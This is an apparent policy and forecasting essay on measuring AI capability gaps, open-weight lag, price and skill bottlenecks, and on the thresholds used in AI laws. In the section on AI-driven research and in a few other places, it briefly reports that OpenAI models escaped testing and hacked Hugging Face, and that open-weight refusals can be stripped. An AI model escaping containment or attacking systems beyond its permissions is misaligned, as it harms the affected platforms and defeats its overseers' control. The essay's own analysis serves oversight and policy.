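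Distillation, or training on a leading model's answers, is one way for followers to copy its abilities, but it requires access to the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, after it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. If developers restrict their most dangerous models most tightly, followers could fall further behind in cyber capability even if their lag in general ability stays the same.

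Chip supply affects how fast the followers themselves improve. Ho and colleagues model capability as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the number of calculations used in training and b represents the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. Using the average, they found that better algorithms alone add about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total rate of 0.55. A developer whose training runs stopped growing would therefore fall behind by about 0.45 months every month, and a lag of six months would become more than 11 after a year. The estimate of 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, which would make the lag after a year anything from 7 to 16 months. The equation also assumes that algorithms improve just as fast for a developer with few chips, which may be too generous, since finding better algorithms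 takes experiments.

Faster research inside the leading companies would also widen the lag. If the leader's rate of progress doubled, as METR thinks Anthropic's has, and the followers' stayed the same, the lag would grow by half a month every month. The change may not be visible in public models at first, because METR's estimate also covers unreleased ones.

The lag can also shrink, since anything that delays only the leader brings its followers closer. For example, OpenAI decided to slow its frontier development in August, after one of its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

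A forecaster can allow for this by weighting scenarios by their probability. A 70% chance of a lag near 5.5 months and a 30% chance of one near 11 give an average of a little over seven months. Someone preparing for attacks with open models should plan for the shorter lag rather than the average, because being ready too soon does less harm than being ready too late.

### The slowest skill and the fastest

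Some questions about AI depend on many skills at once. If a job needs n skills and a model has to do all of it, the date of full automation is the latest of the dates for each skill:

T(job) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

If any one of several abilities would be dangerous by itself, the date that matters is the earliest:

T(danger) = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose each of five skills has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If their arrivals are independent, the chance that all five arrive by then is only 3%, and the chance that at least one does is 97%. If all five always arrive together, both chances are 50%. The more strongly skills improve together, the less a forecaster loses by using a single index.

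METR expects the date when AI research or the wider economy is automated to depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. It estimated time horizons in early 2025 of about 100 minutes for software and about two minutes for computer use. If both had kept doubling every four months, software would have reached eight hours in nine months and computer use in 32. Automating a job that needs both would have to wait for computer use. METR couldn't tell whether skills that start far behind tend to catch up or stagnate, because computer use was almost its only example.

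There is some evidence of such bottlenecks in office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. One small research organisation isn't representative of employers, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with a high index score can do a whole job. Employers can still give a model the parts of a job it does well and leave the rest to a person, so much of the economic effect may come before full automation.

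Cyber capability is closer to the second case, because it can cause harm before a model is any good at other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in reports of software vulnerabilities after Mythos, a sign that AI was already finding flaws at scale.

But a single dangerous ability often has several parts. An attacker may have several routes into a network, each with steps that must all work. An attack can therefore succeed once the hardest step of any one route becomes possible. For example, despite its failures on ExploitBench, K3 completed the simulated company attack once, because that attack doesn't depend on the same kind of exploit. Anyone who had treated browser exploits as a necessary step would have judged the whole attack impossible. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, since it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting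 off alarms.

### How recent forecasts did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

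| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
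| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Forecasts about mathematics were years or decades too late, those about time horizons and revenue were some months too late, and those about the whole economy were about right. Someone who noticed in early 2026 that forecasts were too slow, and moved every predicted date earlier by the same amount, would have made the forecasts for GDP and employment worse.

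This pattern is only suggestive. The table has seven rows, Todd picked the forecasts, and "no large effect yet" is easy to predict correctly over a short period. Even within one row, forecasts may have missed in opposite directions. Todd's own median for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may be too high. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, projected that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

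Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores as if every percentage point were equal. On the S-shaped curve the ECI uses, going from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71 in log-odds, which is close to the 0.81 gained from 10% to 20% and much more than the 0.20 gained from 10% to 12%. A test on which models score 2% can therefore be much closer to saturation than it looks. Splitting the forecast into leader, lag and price would not have prevented either mistake, because both come from misreading a trend.

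### The case for a single trend

A straight line has two numbers to estimate, a starting level and a slope. The hospital's forecast needs at least five, those two plus the typical lag, the starting price and the rate at which prices fall. Each is uncertain, so the range grew from 4.5 months either way to about six. A more detailed forecast can easily be less accurate if its extra numbers are poor guesses.

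The single trend also has much better data. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models is based on 13 record-setting models over 21 months, each scored on several benchmarks, while the trend in open models' ability to write exploits is based on two models and one month. Because most abilities have improved together so far, using a single number loses little accuracy. In Zhu's tests, three factors predicted hidden benchmark scores only slightly better than a plain average.

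A forecaster with many series can also choose the one that gives the desired answer. Five tasks, three groups of users, three start dates and two rates of price decline make 90 possible forecasts. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October, but none in its WeirdML index, so a forecaster could argue from the data that AI had or hadn't sped up. WeirdML may show no acceleration because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for, or because there was too little early data to detect a change.

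These are good reasons to start with the general trend and depart from it only where there is evidence. Suppose the general data give an open-weight lag of 5 months with a standard error of 1.5, and a few cybersecurity tests give 7 months with a standard error of 3. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error gives a combined estimate of 5.4 months. As more cybersecurity results come in, the standard error of the cybersecurity estimate shrinks and the combined estimate moves towards it. The forecaster can limit cherry-picking by publishing the choice of task, group, price and data before looking at the result, then scoring the detailed forecast and the single trend on the same questions.

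The single trend is still not enough to answer the hospital's question, because it contains no information about lag or price. A forecaster who leaves them out is in effect assuming that both are zero. For anyone who can't buy the leading model on the day it comes out, a lag of six months is a better guess than zero.

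## Choosing the measure that fits a policy

Current AI laws and proposals apply when the size of a training run, a company's revenue or a model's ability exceeds a threshold. Officials also cite the American lead over China as a reason to regulate more or less. None of these figures measures harm directly, so a policy can work only if its figure rises and falls with the harm legislators want to prevent.

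### From the harm to the frontier

An official can choose a measure in four steps:

1. Name the harm or goal as an event that someone could later confirm. "Losing the AI race" is too vague. "Criminals with no experts of their own shut down a hospital's network" is specific enough.
2. Ask who would need access to which ability for that event to happen, and how much they could pay.
3. Choose the frontier for that group and that ability.
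4. Fix the test, its version, the setup and the score that will trigger action, before looking at how current models do.

In the hospital example, the criminals can download any open-weight model and may have a few thousand dollars to run it. So the measure to watch is how well the best open-weight model performs on long simulated network attacks. A stronger model that only Anthropic's staff can use is an early warning, but it doesn't help these criminals yet.

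Other policies need other frontiers:

| Policy aim | Whose access matters | Frontier to watch | Problem with using one index of the best models anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse by anyone | Anyone who can rent a server | Best open-weight model in that hazard area | Dates the danger months too early and mixes in unrelated skills |
| Limit how far AI speeds up AI research | Each developer's own staff | Best internal model at each lab | Usually includes a model only after release |
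| Control exports | Developers in the rival country | That country's lag and its computing supply | Leaves out the chips that the controls restrict |
| Prepare for effects on jobs | Employers | Capability and price for each task and modality | Hides weak skills and ignores cost |
| Buy AI for a public agency | The agency | Best model on sale now within a fixed budget | May put first a model that the agency can't afford or use |

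For misuse, access to a model's capabilities depends on its safeguards as well as on whether its weights are public. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. Anyone who runs the model on their own servers can also remove its refusals. Evaluators should test open-weight models without refusals and closed models with their safeguards on. If someone finds a reliable way around a closed model's safeguards, that model belongs in the comparison too until its developer fixes the problem.

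The test also has to measure the hazard itself. CAISI recorded how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The results show that the model's safeguards are weaker than those of the American models tested, but they don't measure how much it would help someone make a weapon.

A rule about AI-driven research has to cover models that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which it can do with a model it never sells. A rule that applies only from public release can also come too late to prevent accidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from testing. Progress has to be measured separately for each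 lab, because a lab can speed up its research only with the models it has.

Judging export controls requires two measures, computing supply and the lag in model scores, because the controls affect supply first and scores later. If a rival's supply shrinks but its lag stays the same, its developers may have found a substitute, such as distillation, or may still be releasing models trained before the controls. If the supply doesn't shrink, the controls aren't working as intended, even if the lag grows.

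Jobs policy needs a measure that combines capability and price for each task. Suppose a task takes an employee half an hour and costs $20 in wages. A model attempts it for $2, and checking each attempt costs another $4 in staff time. If the model succeeds 80% of the time, each success costs $6/0.8, or $7.50, and the employer saves money. If it succeeds 20% of the time, each success costs $30. Cutting the model's price to 20 cents would lower that only to $21, still more than the employee costs. A forecast of the effect on this job therefore needs the model's success rate on this task as well as the token price.

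A public agency faces a simpler choice but often acts on old information. If it picks a model when it drafts a tender and signs the contract nine months later, the frontier will have moved about 10 ECI points at the recent rate. An agency with 100,000 letters to sort and $30,000 to spend could keep a private sample of letters, run every lawfully available model on it just before signing, and choose the one that sorts the most letters correctly for 30 cents each or less. A clause allowing it to switch models each year would help it benefit from later price falls.

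### What current rules count

Most of the laws use training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts and so know which duties will apply, whereas capability tests can't be run until the model exists.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Status in December 2026 | Example of what it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
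| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations | In force | A small model distilled from a stronger one |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 | A strong open-weight model from a company with little revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's | Due to take effect in January 2027 | The same |
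| White House accord | Six named companies | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | Any model from a seventh company |
| Amodei's waiting period | A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" | Proposal for legislation | An equally capable model that is much cheaper to run |

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, even if the model is open-weight. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold itself.

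California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, that count includes later fine-tuning and modification. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm to 50 or more people, damage above $1 billion and systems that escape their developers' control. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have additional duties, including publishing a safety framework every year.

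New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version the legislature first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million. That clause addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, though regulators would have had to prove which model the training data came from. Amendments have since brought the law close to California's, with the same revenue threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier law, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Illinois also requires safety audits.

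### Where compute and revenue fail

Over time, a fixed compute threshold misses more of the models at a given capability level, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach it. Suppose the compute needed falls threefold each year. A capability level that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today, twice California's threshold, would take about 7 × 10^25 in a year, which is below that threshold. In three years it would take about 7 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold too. Both thresholds would then still cover the largest training runs, but they would miss some developers who had reached the capability level that originally worried legislators.

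This may already matter in California. If Anthropic's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations covers every stage of training, those models individually fall below the state's threshold. The law probably still covers Anthropic, because a developer only needs to have started training one model above the threshold, but duties that apply to each frontier model might not apply to most of the models it sells.

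Compute thresholds also leave out the computing power a model uses when answering. A model just below the threshold may solve problems with ten million tokens that a model above it can't solve with one million. And a larger pretraining run doesn't guarantee a more capable system, as GPT-4.5 showed.

Revenue is an even weaker guide to what people can do with a model, especially an open one, because its developer earns nothing from a free download. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it, according to CAISI, but Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. That revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and if it keeps doubling, it will first exceed California's $500 million threshold in 2028. Moonshot AI is growing faster. NDTV reports that its annual recurring revenue rose from roughly $200 million in April 2026 to around $300 million in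 June, and at that rate it would have passed $500 million around September. However, annual recurring revenue extrapolates current subscriptions over a year, so it is not the same as a year's actual revenue.

A revenue threshold, with good reason, spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it rests on the assumption that the most dangerous models come from the richest companies. That is more plausible for AI-driven research, which needs a lot of computing power, than for misuse of downloaded models. A state could still exempt small companies from paperwork but require incident reports and hazard tests from those that publish model weights.

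California is still debating the choice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) includes which companies the policy should cover among the decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. It adds that California still has to respond to the risk of AI fully automating AI research. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it.

### Rules that name companies

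The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, doesn't use a threshold. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called these voluntary standards "morally binding".

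According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

Unlike a threshold, a list of named companies applies to everything a company builds, including models that are cheap, open or never released, and a company can't escape it by training just below the cutoff. Because the accord's controls start during training, it suits AI-driven research better than a law that starts at release. But a company that falls behind the frontier stays on the list, and a new leader joins only if invited.

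The companies included also vary from one agreement to another. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Microsoft is not among the accord's six signatories. No Chinese company is either, so the accord does almost nothing to address misuse of the strongest open-weight models.

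### A waiting period before AI builds the next AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes five elements for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules for pacing the frontier. The speed limit, the newest idea, would require a company that has a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

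Unlike a compute threshold, this trigger is closely tied to the harm. It applies to internal models as soon as they exist, and it concerns the use that Amodei considers dangerous. But "significantly greater" is hard to define because it depends on the measure. An agency that used pretraining loss would have seen almost no gain from GPT-4o to the far more capable o3, and would have allowed o3 to be used immediately to develop its successor.

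The effect of the rule also depends on which earlier model the agency compares a new one with. Suppose the wait applies to a gain of at least five index points, and a developer finishes a model every two months, each three points better than the last. If the agency compares each model with the previous one, the developer gains 18 points a year and never waits. If it compares each model with the last one that completed a wait, every second model triggers the rule. Even then, the agency will find it hard to establish a five-point gain when the new model's score could be off by three points in either direction.

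Omitting price is a more serious problem. A lab that makes its best model ten times cheaper to run can afford ten times as many copies for research, but the cheaper version is no more capable, so it triggers no wait. A limit on the total computing power that a lab uses for AI research would cover this case better, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sees more promise in such caps than in capability thresholds. Caps don't account for research becoming more efficient, so a law could use both caps and capability thresholds.

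Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. They also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, so a rule limited to "significantly greater" capabilities should delay automation by less.

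Anthropic has begun a shorter wait of its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days and may lengthen that over time. Lifland expects this to delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic keeps it up. Safety work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides where it ends and capability work begins. The objection would also apply to the legal version if companies drew that line themselves. Evaluators inside the companies could check where they draw it, which is a good reason to treat the legal wait and the evaluators, two of Amodei's five elements, as a package.

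### One lead, opposite policies

In 2026, both supporters and opponents of slowing down American AI based their arguments on the lead over China. Opponents argued that the lead was too small to risk. In June, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, according to Axios. After Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, he argued that the country couldn't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

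Supporters of slowing down thought the United States was far enough ahead of China to give up some of its lead for safety. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei called for a slower pace in a September essay but insisted that China must not overtake the United States as a result. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considered the two positions consistent because China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger Western dominance. Alberto also reports that Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". By late November, the gap on one widely cited index had grown, which gave supporters a newer figure to quote. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and puts its real advantage higher than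 Amodei does.

Yet Sacks and Amodei hardly disagree about the size of the lead. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China, a range that includes Sacks's estimate of six to nine months. They disagree about what a lead of that size allows. Lifland accepts that the lead is short but draws a third conclusion, that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China, because making advanced AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead.

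The gap figure therefore helps settle the argument only when compared with the delay a particular policy would cause. If the proposed waiting period delays American research by two months and doesn't affect China, it uses up between a sixth and a third of a lead of six to 12 months. That loss is tolerable if the lead is really that long, but the same delay would erase a lead of only weeks. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a delay that long would exceed every recent estimate of China's general lag unless China slowed down too. This may explain why he combines pacing with tighter chip controls and talks with Beijing.

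The choice of measure matters most for claims that Chinese models are only weeks behind American ones. Kimi K3's estimated lag ranged from about one month to six, depending on the index and method, and the model was especially weak at exploit development. Anyone who cites a gap to oppose a safety rule should say which abilities the rule concerns. A small gap in coding preference ratings is weak evidence that China could exploit an American delay in automated AI research, which also requires large amounts of computing power.

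A lag measured from past progress also can't show what would happen during an American slowdown. If Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and chips, their progress should slow as they approach a stalled American frontier, so they might catch up without overtaking it. If most of their progress is their own, they would overtake it. thezvi's confidence depends partly on Chinese developers relying heavily on American models and chips.

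### The case for fewer measures

Using a separate measure for each policy also has drawbacks. If ten gaps are published, lobbyists can accurately quote the smallest to oppose a rule or the largest to support it. Companies can exploit the variety too. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that labs will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". More measures could lead labs to write more documents only for the law.

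Complicated rules are also hard to follow. A start-up can compare one compute estimate with one threshold in an afternoon, but it may need a law firm to work out whether its model is near the frontier in four hazard areas. Adding tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a law has five independent tests, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Requiring a model to cross all five thresholds would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the law would then miss a model that is dangerous in only one way.

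These are strong arguments against putting every measure into every rule, but weaker ones against giving each rule the measure that fits its purpose. A compute threshold can remain as a low-cost first screen, so developers know before training whether they need to prepare for tests. The heavier duties could then depend on a capability test in the relevant hazard area, run by someone other than the developer. Most small companies would never reach the threshold. To catch cheaply trained or distilled models that fall below it, a regulator would need the power to order a test when a model's public results are unusually strong for its size.

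Cherry-picking is easiest when people choose a measure after seeing the results. A government can prevent much of it by announcing in advance which figures it will use, then publishing them all on the same day, from the same set of models, with their margins of error. An official could still quote the smallest gap, but readers could compare it with the others. The government should also specify in advance which version of each index it will use and what will happen when the publisher replaces it. When the Artificial Analysis index changed version in October 2026, China's gap quadrupled overnight. A law that referred only to "the index" could have changed in effect without a vote.
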